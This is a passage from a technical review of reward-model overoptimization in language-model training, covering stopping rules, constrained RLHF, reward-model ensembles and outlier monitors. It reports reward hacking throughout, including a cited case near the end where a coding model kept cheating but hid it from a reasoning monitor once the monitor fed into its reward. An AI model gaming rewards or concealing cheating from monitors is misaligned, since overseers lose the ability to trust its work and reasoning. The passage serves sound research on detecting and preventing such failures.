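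HedgeTune may be more useful for soft best-of-n, which also draws n outputs but then picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the proxy score. With a small λ, all the outputs are almost equally likely to be picked, and with a very large λ, the top scorer is always picked. For a fixed n, the peak lies at the λ where true reward and proxy percentile are uncorrelated among the candidates, averaged over many sets of draws. In the experiment with 60,000 summaries, when the proxy misranked only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ gained about 10% over ordinary best-of-n at the same n, once n reached about 50. But a smaller n also avoids the decline in ordinary best-of-n. In the second experiment, soft best-of-n reached the same maximum as ordinary best-of-n at its best n. Tuning λ therefore mainly protects a developer who has already set n too high. Khalaf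 and colleagues warn that the calculation can be numerically unstable for soft best-of-n.

### How many labels a large n needs

HedgeTune's labels come from ordinary outputs, but best-of-n at a large n depends almost entirely on the top few. The estimate of V(n) gives an output at percentile u the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹. This weight averages 1, and its square averages n²/(2n − 1). By the standard formula for weighted samples, M random labels carry as much information as

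M · (2n − 1)/n² ≈ 2M/n

labels on actual best-of-n outputs. The table shows what this means for 10,000 random labels if true reward is a win rate near 50%.

| n | Equivalent number of labels | Standard error of the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,900 | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 199 | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | 11 points |
| 10,000 | 2 | 35 points |

At n = 1,000, the 10,000 labels give the same precision a developer could get by running best-of-1,000 on 20 prompts and labeling only the 20 winners.

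Locating the peak is harder still, because the developer has to distinguish a small slope from zero. In the invented best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at about 1,400 samples. At n = 100, true reward rises by 0.06 standard deviations each time n grows by a factor of 2.7. Estimating that slope with a standard error half its size takes about 26,000 random labels, assuming true scores vary as much among the top outputs as elsewhere. Confirming the decline at n = 60,000 would take about 34 million labels.

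A developer needs far fewer true labels if they choose which outputs to label. Proxy scores require only computation, so the developer can generate a large pool, rank it by proxy score and label mostly outputs near the top. For example, they could label equal numbers of outputs ranked in the top 0.1% to 1% and in the top 1% to 10%, then correct for the uneven sampling when averaging. With pools of 12,600 responses per prompt, 10,000 labels chosen this way would be worth about 4,000 at n = 1,000, compared with 20 if chosen at random. They would also be worth about 4,000 at n = 10 or 100.

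The amount of computation doesn't fall, because the developer still has to generate and score the whole pool. But when labels come from people or expensive judges, the number of labels is usually the tighter limit, and choosing samples to label at random wastes nearly all of the labels when n is large. Spreading the labels over many prompts also helps, since true reward peaks at different points for different prompts.

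### Turning the peak into a proxy-score threshold

A developer using best-of-n can take every measurement from one pool of outputs, but with reinforcement learning, someone has to train a policy past the peak to see where it was. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) did this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They recorded the proxy score at which true reward was highest, which they call the proxy point, and then trained again with a constraint that held the proxy score there. This method is close to the satisficing agent described earlier, with a threshold chosen by measurement.

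The researchers used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. The proxy combined METEOR, which measures how closely a reply's wording matches a human reply, with an intent score, which is 1 if a classifier puts the reply in the same category as the human reply (such as a question or a piece of information) and 0 otherwise. The true reward averaged six other automatic measures, three of lexical quality and three of diversity. The researchers chose these measures so that true reward would peak and fall under both parts of the proxy, and didn't intend them to represent human preferences. Because the peak was built in, the experiment tests what a developer can do about one but doesn't show how often peaks occur.

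Moskovitz and colleagues first trained policies on one proxy at a time, without a KL penalty and with five runs for each. True reward rose and then fell in both cases. The constrained training that worked best then used the objective

−KL(π ‖ π₀) + μ₁( E[r₁] − θ₁ ) + μ₂( E[r₂] − θ₂ )

where r₁ and r₂ are the two proxy rewards and θ₁ and θ₂ are their proxy points. The weights μ₁ and μ₂ are Lagrange multipliers, which training adjusts as it goes. If the average of r₁ is below θ₁, μ₁ increases and the policy works harder to raise that score. If the average is above θ₁, μ₁ decreases, and it can become negative, so that training pushes the score back down. The KL term meanwhile keeps the policy as close to the reference policy as the targets allow.

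With only one proxy, the constraint has the same ideal policy as an ordinary KL penalty of strength β = 1/μ, so it only adds a way to find the β that leads to the chosen score. With several proxies, it also finds their relative weights, which developers otherwise set by trial and error.

Holding both scores at their targets gave higher true reward than ordinary PPO, even though the researchers used ten trial runs to choose PPO's fixed weights, the same number they used to find the proxy points. The advantage persisted when they trained for three times as long. A version that only required each score to reach its target did slightly worse by the end, possibly because the intent score kept rising past its proxy point. Maximizing the rewards with the proxy points as upper limits, probably the most obvious way to build a satisficer, also did worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to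 unstable training.

They also tested wrong thresholds. With thresholds 10% too low, true reward rose faster at first but leveled off lower. With thresholds 10% too high, the policy optimized the proxies beyond the point where they were useful, which also hurt true reward. A percentage makes sense for METEOR and the intent score, which have natural zeros. For a reward model with an arbitrary zero, a developer would have to measure the margin from the reference policy's average score.

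### When two proxies rise together

The correlation between the two proxies moved their proxy points. Suppose true reward is highest when both scores have risen by 1 point, and falls with the squared distance from that point. If training on either proxy alone also raises the other by half as much, true reward in each single-proxy run peaks when the trained score has risen by 1.2 points. A developer who set both thresholds at 1.2 would overshoot the real peak of 1 on both proxies.

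To allow for this, Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface for true reward as a function of both scores and took its highest point, an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23, as joint thresholds. Later training with these thresholds gave better results than training with the separate ones, which is stronger evidence for them than the fit is. The surface was a polynomial of degree 10, which has 66 coefficients in two variables, and all the data came from policies trained on one proxy or the other. The researchers hid the regions with little data, a step they call purely heuristic. No single run had reached the highest point, so its location was a prediction.

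With more proxies, mapping the surface this way would become impractical because the number of combinations grows quickly. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore tried to find the thresholds during a single run, using a standard search method, Nelder–Mead. For two proxies, the search keeps three pairs of thresholds. The researchers train the policy toward each pair and measure the true reward where it ends up. The search then replaces the pair with the lowest true reward, usually with one on the opposite side of the other two, and repeats.

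This run took 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten trial runs and a final run of 128,000 steps each. The search achieved strong results, but in one example it settled on a lower peak than the best one on the fitted surface. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that only a small range of threshold pairs was achievable, so the starting pairs may already have included a decent one. The method also depends on the policy being able to recover after it overshoots. A developer could reduce this dependence by returning to a saved copy of the policy before trying the next pair.

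### Does a proxy-score threshold hold?

The proxy points came from runs without a KL penalty, but the constrained runs minimized KL. If minimizing KL raises the proxy score at a given gold reward, as the KL penalty did for Gao and colleagues, gold reward in a constrained run peaks at a higher proxy score than the one recorded, and the threshold stops the run a little early. A developer who recorded the threshold with a penalty and then trained without one would stop too late, after gold reward had started to fall, which is more harmful.

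*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, a 2025 replication, suggests a more serious problem. It tested the constrained method on a 7-billion-parameter policy, with learned reward models of up to 2.7 billion parameters as proxies and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The researchers trained past the peak several times and used the lowest, most conservative proxy point. This adds a safety margin, but its size depends on chance and on the number of runs. If proxy points are normally distributed across runs, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of five is 1.16 below.

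The constraint kept the proxy reward near the threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* concludes that proxy reward alone may not be enough to define a threshold for overoptimization. The policy's answers also varied unpredictably in length during training. Many policies have the same average proxy score, and continued training can move between them. In theory, the KL term should select the one closest to the reference policy, but training evidently didn't settle there.

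The team ran this replication as a comparison for their own method, so they had less reason to tune it carefully, and they changed how the multipliers were limited. Even so, it is a more realistic test than GPT-2 with word-overlap scores, and its result is evidence against assuming that a policy can safely keep training while its proxy score is held at the threshold. Stopping training when the score reaches the threshold should be safer.

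A developer optimizing a single proxy in a single run may not need the threshold. If they measure true reward while training past the peak, they can save copies of the policy and keep the best one. Retraining to a threshold is worthwhile when the developer has several proxies to balance or plans to reuse the threshold on other policies. Moskovitz and colleagues tested it with several proxies but did not test reusing thresholds on other policies.

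### Stopping when evaluations decline

Saving copies of the policy and keeping the best one still wastes compute on training after the peak. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed a stopping rule to reduce this waste on platforms where many customers train models on shared processors. The platform regularly evaluates each policy with a measure other than the reward model, such as a benchmark or a win rate. If the score falls twice in a row, the platform ends the run, frees the processors and keeps the best saved copy.

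They compared the rule with two alternatives. One stopped every reinforcement learning run at a fixed 50% or 65% of its planned length, and the other stopped a run when its training loss leveled off. In the table, precision is the share of stopped runs that were overoptimizing, recall is the share of overoptimizing runs that the rule stopped, and the false-positive rate is the share of runs that weren't overoptimizing that the rule stopped.

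| Rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 50% or 65% of the run | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| EvalStop | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |

The reported false-positive rates look too low. Zhang and colleagues describe them as shares of healthy reinforcement learning runs, but a rule that stops every reinforcement learning run at a fixed point would stop all the healthy ones, not 64.5%. The figures make sense if the healthy runs also include other kinds of fine-tuning, which made up a fifth of the workload and which the fixed rule ignores. Among healthy reinforcement learning runs alone, EvalStop's rate would be a little over 2%, still very low.

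A larger reservation is that all of the runs were simulated, and no model was trained. In 60% of the reinforcement learning runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then dropped by 0.1 to 0.3. In the other 40%, it rose steadily apart from noise. The simulated training loss leveled off at about the same time in both groups, so a rule based on loss had little chance of distinguishing them. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is replaying the rule on real training records.

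The simulation still shows how the rule depends on its settings. With an evaluation after every 15% of the run, a policy that peaks at 60% has its second decline at 90%, so the rule saved only 9.9% of the planned computation. Evaluating every 5% saved 24.1%, and evaluating every 30% saved 0.7%. Waiting for four declines instead of two made the rule almost useless, because most runs ended before the fourth decline.

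However, widely spaced evaluations reduce the quality of the chosen policy only slightly. If d grows in proportion to training time and evaluations happen every 15% of the run, a peak between 55% and 75% of the run is within about 11% of d* of the nearest evaluation. Under the reinforcement learning formula, keeping the policy saved at that evaluation loses less than 1% of the peak gain.

### How noisy the evaluations can be

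The rule also depends on accurate evaluations. Zhang and colleagues varied the random error in each score. The table adds the number of comparisons that would give the same error if the score were a win rate near 50%.

| Standard error of each evaluation | Comparisons per evaluation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 280 | 96.6% | 97.6% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 91.3% | 88.9% |
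| 0.12 | 17 | 81.1% | 69.6% |

Six evaluations of 280 comparisons each would cost about $500 at the earlier price of about 30 cents per comparison. That is affordable, but the simulated declines were 10 to 30 points, and detecting smaller declines would take far more labels.

True reward rises steadily in the healthy runs, which also makes the task easier than it may be in practice. If true reward has leveled off and the errors in successive evaluations are independent, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of falling twice, and the chance that this happens at least once within ten evaluations is 77%. Stopping on a plateau does little harm if true reward would have stayed flat, but more if it would have risen later, as it did in some of Khalaf and colleagues' best-of-n runs.

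Noise also inflates the score of the policy that the developer keeps. If seven saved copies are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average. The developer should therefore measure the chosen copy again on prompts that were not used to choose it.

The great advantage of evaluating during training is that it doesn't assume a particular shape for the curve. A formula fitted to early data would miss a sudden decline like the one Khalifa and colleagues saw. An evaluation soon after the decline would catch it, and a copy of the model saved before the exploit spread would still be good.

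## Stopping rules that need no true scores

Some stopping rules replace true scores with an assumption about how the proxy fails. The developer calculates a quantity from the proxy scores or the models and stops optimizing when that quantity crosses a limit. A rule based on a poorly chosen quantity is nearly useless, as training loss was in the simulations by Zhang and colleagues. Other rules work better, but no experiment has yet shown that any of them reliably predicts where true reward peaks. Some stop optimization far short of the peak, and others stop it only after the outputs have visibly deteriorated.

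### A safe stopping point from a known angle

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping rule with a guarantee for finite decision processes, in which an agent moves among a limited number of states by choosing from a limited number of actions. Any policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat faces. A policy's expected reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that state. A reward function is therefore a direction in this space, and policies further along it earn more.

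The proxy and the true reward are two directions with an angle θ between them. Suppose a developer optimizes the proxy by steepest ascent from a point inside the polytope. The policy first moves in the proxy's direction, and true reward rises if θ is below 90°. When the policy reaches a face of the polytope, it turns and follows the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Moving in that direction may lower the true reward.

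For example, let θ be 40°, and suppose a face turns the path by 60°. If the path turns away from the true reward's direction, its angle to that direction becomes 100° and true reward starts to fall. If it turns toward that direction, the angle becomes 20° and true reward rises faster than before. The proxy rises at half its maximum rate in both cases, so the developer can't tell from proxy scores alone which way the path has turned.

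The rule guards against the worse turn. If the path makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, its angle with the true reward's direction is at most φ + θ. True reward can't fall while that sum is 90° or less. Since cos φ is the proxy's current rate of gain divided by its maximum rate, the developer should stop as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · (maximum rate of gain)

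With θ = 40°, the rule is to stop when the rate of gain drops below 64% of its maximum. The paper's pseudocode appears to reverse the inequality, so implementations should follow the theorem. Under steepest ascent, the rate of gain never recovers after it drops, and the researchers proved that no other point on the path guarantees more true reward.

They tested the rule in small grid worlds and in randomly generated and tree-shaped problems. True reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule and never fell with it, but stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. This loss, which surprised the researchers, was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. In about four-fifths of the experiments there was no decline to prevent, so stopping early could only reduce reward. The researchers recommend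 the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

The guarantee also requires θ to be an upper limit on the actual angle. If the angle is larger than θ, the result can be as bad as optimizing with no stopping rule.

### How could a developer know the angle?

The paper suggests estimating the angle from the learning method and the amount of training data, or measuring it with expensive judgments such as those of experts. If we treat each prompt to a language model as a one-step problem in which every possible answer is an action, cos θ is the correlation between proxy and true reward across all possible answers, each counted equally. A developer can't measure that correlation by sampling from the policy, because almost all possible answers are gibberish that the policy never writes.

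The rule would also stop a language model's training almost immediately. If training shifts probability among K answers out of N possible ones, and scores vary about as much among the K as among the N, the proxy's rate of gain is at most about √(K/N) of its maximum. With 10,000 answers out of a trillion, this bound is 0.01%, so the rule would stop training before the first step unless θ were below 0.006°.

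A developer could avoid both problems by sampling a fixed pool of answers for each prompt and only changing their weights. Then cos θ is the correlation between proxy and true reward within the pool, which a few hundred true scores would estimate well. The developer needs those scores only once, before optimizing, but the rule stops optimization very early. If proxy scores are normally distributed and their correlation with true reward is 0.9, steepest ascent stops when the average proxy score has risen by about 1.25 standard deviations, roughly the gain from best-of-6. With a correlation of 0.5, it stops at roughly the gain from best-of-2. If the proxy's errors are independent normal noise, true reward would have kept rising past both stopping points. The developer gives up that gain so that the rule is safe for every true reward with the same correlation.

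The researchers also mention that a developer could treat the stopping point as a signal to collect more information about the true reward, narrow the angle and then continue optimizing, though they leave this mostly to future work. This approach may suit language models better than a final stop, because each new batch of labels would allow more optimization.

### Outliers in the reward model's representation

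In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for overoptimization inside the reward model. Their reward model compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, 128 in the best version, and calculates the score from that list. Training combines the usual loss on comparisons with a penalty on the KL divergence between the list's distribution and a fixed normal distribution. The penalty is lowest when the list contains no information about the answer, so training favors keeping only details that help predict preferences.

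The researchers found that overoptimized answers tend to lie far from the reference policy's answers in this compressed space. Their cluster separation index measures the separation in four steps:

1. Sample answers from the reference policy and from the policy in training, and compress them.
2. Group the trained policy's answers into clusters.
3. Measure the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest answer from the reference policy.
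4. Multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster, and add up the results.

When a 7-billion-parameter policy was trained on conversations against a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The index stayed much lower throughout training against InfoRM.

Miao and colleagues didn't report how well the index tracked a decline in gold reward. They ran some experiments with a gold model but calculated the index in others that had none. In those, the index rose when outliers appeared, which is close to true by definition. The independent evidence comes from GPT-4, which labeled answers as overoptimized if they were very repetitive, needlessly cautious or far off topic. Such obvious failures probably become common only after true reward has begun to fall, so the peak may have come well before step 600.

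The pattern held on 16 datasets, but these only supplied prompts for sampling answers, so the results probably come from a few training runs rather than 16 independent ones. The method also failed with the internal representation of a standard reward model, where outliers were often normal answers. A developer who optimizes against a standard reward model would therefore have to train an InfoRM model as well to monitor the run.

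For automatic stopping, Miao and colleagues divide the latest change in the index by the average of all earlier changes and stop when the ratio exceeds 10. This rule catches only sudden jumps. If earlier changes averaged 50, a jump of 600 between two evaluations gives a ratio of 12 and stops the run. If the same rise is spread evenly over two evaluations, the first ratio is 6 and the second is lower, so training continues. They acknowledge that their monitoring lags behind the policy, so a developer who uses it should go back to a copy of the policy saved before the jump.

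The index may be more useful for choosing settings. The version of InfoRM with the lowest index also produced the policy with the highest win rate over its starting model, 75.8% as judged by GPT-4. However, each version compresses answers differently, so distances aren't strictly comparable between versions.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) later extended this method to make the scale easier to interpret. It measures how far each answer lies from the average reference answer, relative to how widely the reference answers spread in each direction. If the reference answers follow a normal distribution, a standard formula gives the probability that an ordinary answer would lie at least that far out. The index is the share of answers for which this probability is below a threshold such as 1%. At that threshold, about 1% of ordinary answers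 would fall below it by chance, which gives developers a baseline. The outliers appeared with four language models and 15 datasets, but GPT-4 again judged which answers were overoptimized, so these results don't show how the index relates to the peak.

### Competition between correct and wrong answers

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) proposes a rule that directly estimates a stopping point for best-of-n on problems with a right answer. Best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores are normally distributed within each group, the outcome depends on each group's mean and spread.

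| Scores of correct answers, compared with wrong ones | Accuracy at small n | Accuracy as n grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Higher mean, equal or wider spread | Rises | Approaches 100% |
| Higher mean, narrower spread | Rises | Approaches 0% |
| Lower mean, wider spread | Falls | Approaches 100% |
| Lower mean, equal or narrower spread | Falls | Approaches 0% |

The means matter most at small n, when best-of-n compares fairly typical answers. The spreads matter most at large n, because the highest of n normal scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. When correct answers have the higher mean and the narrower spread, accuracy rises and then falls. Setting the two maxima equal gives the n at which the best wrong answer catches up:

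n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)² )

with c for correct answers and w for wrong ones. In this case, the share of correct answers at each score rises and then falls as the score increases, so Gui and colleagues' theorem rules out a second peak on the same problem.

n* marks the crossover, not the peak in accuracy, but the two can be close. Suppose half of all answers are correct, the means are 1 and 0, and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5. The formula gives n* = 7.4. Accuracy peaks at about n = 5 and is less than 1 percentage point lower at n = 7.

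HedgeTune, the calibration method of Khalaf and colleagues, needs true scores to find such a point. Yano and colleagues instead fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the proxy scores of the answers sampled so far. They assume the component with the higher mean represents correct answers and the other represents wrong ones. They stop sampling once they have at least 32 answers, the lower-mean component has the wider spread, and the estimated n* is no larger than the number of answers drawn.

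The estimate is very sensitive to the spreads. On grade-school mathematics problems, one reward model gave correct answers an average score of 4.2 with a variance of 1.9, and wrong answers an average of 1.1 with a variance of 5.3. A problem with these values would have an n* of about 280. Overestimating the difference in standard deviations by 10% lowers the estimate to about 105, and underestimating it by 10% raises the estimate to about 1,040. After 32 samples, half of them correct, the standard error of that difference would be about 50% of its value, even for a developer who knew which answers were correct.

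The assumption that scores are normally distributed is also doubtful. In one setting, the scores that an 8-billion-parameter reward model gave to wrong answers passed a test for normality on only about 9% of problems. The rule depends on the highest scores, where a slight departure from normality may matter more than it does near the average.

### How well the rule worked

Yano and colleagues tested the rule on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pair. The table shows accuracy for four reward models on the problems where best-of-n eventually got worse.

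| Reward model | n = 32 | n = 8,192, no stopping | Budget of 8,192, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

The rule prevented only about 30 to 45% of the loss between n = 32 and n = 8,192, so on many of these problems it must have stopped too late or not at all. A fixed cap of 32 samples would have done better on them but lowered accuracy across all problems by 3 to 6 percentage points. Without the rule, accuracy across all problems was still rising at n = 8,192 for each of the four reward models, so the peaks exist only on individual problems. The rule's clearest benefit so far is that it saved 21 to 32% of the compute at the largest budget while leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged or slightly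 better.

Stopping does harm when correct answers have a lower mean and a wider spread than wrong ones. Accuracy then falls at first and recovers at large n, but the rule treats the correct answers as wrong and may stop before the recovery. If correct answers have a lower mean and a narrower spread, every extra sample lowers accuracy, but the rule never stops.

Yano and colleagues used the true labels to count how often these cases occur. Correct answers had the higher mean and the narrower spread, the case the rule is designed for, in 70.8% of all combinations. The case where stopping can do harm made up 1.4%. If the rule acts only when the means differ by at least 1 point, these shares drop to 57.2% and 0.4%, so the stricter rule would still cover about 81% of the cases it is designed for. The 57.2% is a share of all combinations, although the paper describes it as a share of possible hacking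 cases.

These counts are reassuring about harm, but they overstate how often there is a peak to find. The 70.8% includes every combination in which wrong answers have even a slightly wider spread, however far away the decline is. With another reward model and a harder set of mathematics problems, correct and wrong answers had average scores of −3.8 and −5.3 and variances of 2.3 and 2.5, so the formula gives an n* of about 10^117. The counts also depend on the developer knowing the real means and spreads, but the rule has to estimate them from a mixture whose components may not separate correct answers from wrong ones. On a hard problem, both components could be wrong answers of different kinds.

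### Warning signs inside the policy

KL divergence is the most common label-free measure during training, but it doesn't register the direction of a change. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, note that a policy can adopt a flattering tone at little cost in KL. Their survey describes several alternatives:

- Stress tests alter the policy's answers during training, changing the formatting of some and damaging the meaning of others. If the reward model reacts more to formatting than to meaning, the recent gains in score are suspect.
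- An auxiliary network examines the reward model's internal representation and learns to separate real improvements from exploits.
- A measure called energy loss tracks the size of the activations in the policy's final layer. These shrink sharply when the policy starts ignoring the prompt and writing to a template. The measure requires almost no extra computation.

Other differences appear in the policy's parameters and internal states. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the direction of parameter updates changed much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found that the policy's internal states differed clearly between groups of eight overoptimized and eight normal answers, in an experiment where the reward model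 had accidentally learned to favor apologies. Telling good runs or answers from bad ones is easier than giving a warning, though, because a measure can separate them perfectly at the end of training even if it changes only after true reward has peaked.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* has better evidence on timing. It tracks a score called PRIME for how far a model has internalized the proxy reward. On average, this score passed 0.35 near step 124, and the share of answers that cheated reached 25% near step 164. Cheating reached that level sooner when the score was higher, within about 20 steps from a score of 0.55 compared with more than 60 from a score of 0.15. The score also predicted cheating 20 steps ahead among models that still cheated rarely, so it gives developers information that the current cheating rate doesn't.

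A 40-step lead gives a developer enough time to act. If d grows in proportion to training time, step 124 is at 76% of the distance to frequent cheating, so stopping there leaves about the same safety margin that suits a fitted curve. But the researchers call the 0.35 limit descriptive, and a developer would need runs with known cheating to find the right limit for another model or task. True reward may also peak before a quarter of the answers involve cheating.

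Deng and colleagues' simulator in *SimHack* can forecast even earlier, because it needs no training run of the target model. It too depends on reference runs in which someone has identified the hacks, so the two methods that come closest to forecasting still rely on true labels from earlier runs.

Wang and colleagues warn that a signal used to stop training can itself become a target. They cite an experiment in which a monitor read a coding model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the monitor's verdict became part of the reward, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. Using a signal only to stop a run is safer, since the policy gets no reward for keeping the signal low. But a developer who keeps adjusting the training settings until the signal stops triggering is also selecting for policies that avoid triggering it. The 2025 extension of InfoRM raises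 the same concern because it also penalizes answers that are far from the reference answers, which makes a low share of outliers weaker evidence that the answers are still good.

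## Scoring methods that delay or remove the decline

Stopping rules limit how far a developer optimizes against a reward model without changing it. Some researchers prefer to change the score, or how it selects outputs, so that true reward no longer falls. One reason, given by Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, is that a developer may be unable to know the n at which best-of-n starts to do harm, especially for a single prompt. A KL penalty and soft best-of-n make optimization gentler, but they don't distinguish deserved high scores from mistaken ones.

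### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models that all score the same output. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and combined their scores in three ways:

- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the five scores, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement

Suppose four models score an answer at 1 and the fifth overrates it at 6. The mean is 2, the lowest score is 1, and the variance is 4, so the third rule gives 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0 when λ = 0.5. An answer that all five models score at 1.5 gets 1.5 under every rule. The mean therefore favors the first answer, while the other two rules favor the second.

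Taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models only makes sense if the models share a zero point, but training on comparisons leaves each model's zero point arbitrary for each prompt. If the zero points differ, the lowest score tends to come from the model with the lowest zero point, and the ensemble behaves like that one model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevented this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

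Coste and colleagues' main best-of-n experiment used proxies with 44 million parameters and up to 12,500 samples. Gold reward did not decline with the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. It still declined with the mean when the labels were noisy. At 12,500 samples, the ensembles' gold reward was about 30% higher than the single models' average with clean labels and about 75% higher with noisy ones. Part of the 75% gain arises because the single models' gold reward had already fallen by then, which a developer could also have avoided by choosing a smaller n. With clean labels, they found a decline hard to observe even without an ensemble, so its absence there is weak evidence that ensembles prevent it.

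Under PPO without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed the rest without notably reducing gold reward, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2. Gold reward also held up when the researchers extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. This doesn't establish their conclusion that ensembles remove the need for early stopping, because the long run kept the KL penalty. The penalty can make a policy settle at some distance from the reference policy, so the extra steps may have added little optimization.

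### Errors that every member shares

Each reward model in an ensemble has some error of its own and some that it shares with the other models. If the individual errors are independent, averaging five models cuts their variance by 80%, but it doesn't reduce the shared error. Penalizing disagreement doesn't correct the shared error either, because that error doesn't make the models' scores differ.

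Eisenstein and colleagues studied this with human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, as Coste and colleagues' did. On ordinary summaries, the 3-billion-parameter reward models were all about equally accurate. But when two of them each scored the same 64 summaries, they gave the same one the top score 43% of the time if they shared pretraining and 26% if they didn't.

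The more varied ensembles did better. Best-of-64 summaries beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90.0% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. A larger reward model judged the comparisons.

For reinforcement learning, the team trained policies for 20,000 steps at each of several KL penalty weights. For ensembles that used the mean, the table shows the weight at which the larger reward model gave the highest average score. A smaller weight allows more optimization. "None" means the score was still rising at the weakest penalty tested.

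| Task and reward model parameters | Single model | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, 220 million | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 0.05 | None | None |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 0.025 | None | None |
| Summaries, 220 million | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 0.03 | 0.03 | None |
| Summaries, 3 billion | None | None | None |

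Ensembles of the smallest reward models either moved the peak or left it in place, and ensembles of larger ones usually moved it out of the tested range. Where a peak remained, the decline after it was sometimes smaller than with a single model. In the first row, the single model's judged reward fell from 1.43 at the peak to −0.35 at a weight of 0.025, while the judged reward for the ensemble with different pretraining fell from 1.75 to 1.22.

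The entries marked "none" are less reassuring than they look, because the judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the proxies. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a general language model that wasn't trained on those comparisons, to judge the policies trained with the 3-billion-parameter reward models. Its judgments showed more overoptimization, with win rates falling as KL grew.

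The team then looked for flaws that whole ensembles shared. About 8% of the dialogue answers in the preference data were lists, among preferred and rejected answers alike. Training against an ensemble raised the share to roughly 50%. Summaries of posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original, whereas policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. Every ensemble member scored these changes as improvements, so combining their scores did not prevent them.

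Pretraining several models also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less, such as several output layers on one shared model, a small set of added parameters for each member, and a single model made by averaging the parameters of several. Members built from one pretrained model are likely to keep the errors from its pretraining.

### Limiting how much weight an output can gain

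Huang and colleagues explain why plain best-of-n can degrade at large n even when the reward model is accurate on average. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's outputs. The square of best-of-n's weights averages n²/(2n − 1), as before, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average size of the error among selected outputs is at most

ε · n / √(2n − 1) ≈ ε √(n/2)

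If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 0.23 at n = 10 and 0.71 at n = 100. So a reward model that is usually right can be badly wrong about the outputs that best-of-n selects. With a small n, however, the developer may not draw any good outputs, so the best n balances these two risks.

Huang and colleagues proved that for any n there are cases where best-of-n loses roughly as much true reward as this limit suggests, but these are worst cases.

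Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each output the weight

w(y) = max( 0, (r(y) − c) / β )

where r(y) is the proxy score, β sets the strength of the restraint, and c is a cutoff that makes the weights average 1. The developer draws a batch of outputs, calculates c, and then goes through the outputs, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight until one is accepted. Above the cutoff, the weight rises in a straight line, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. No output can become more than about R/β times as likely as before, where R is the range of possible rewards, however many samples the developer draws.

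In return, the method guarantees that, for any fixed β and a large enough n, true reward can't fall below a certain level. True reward may still peak and decline if it starts out above that level, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

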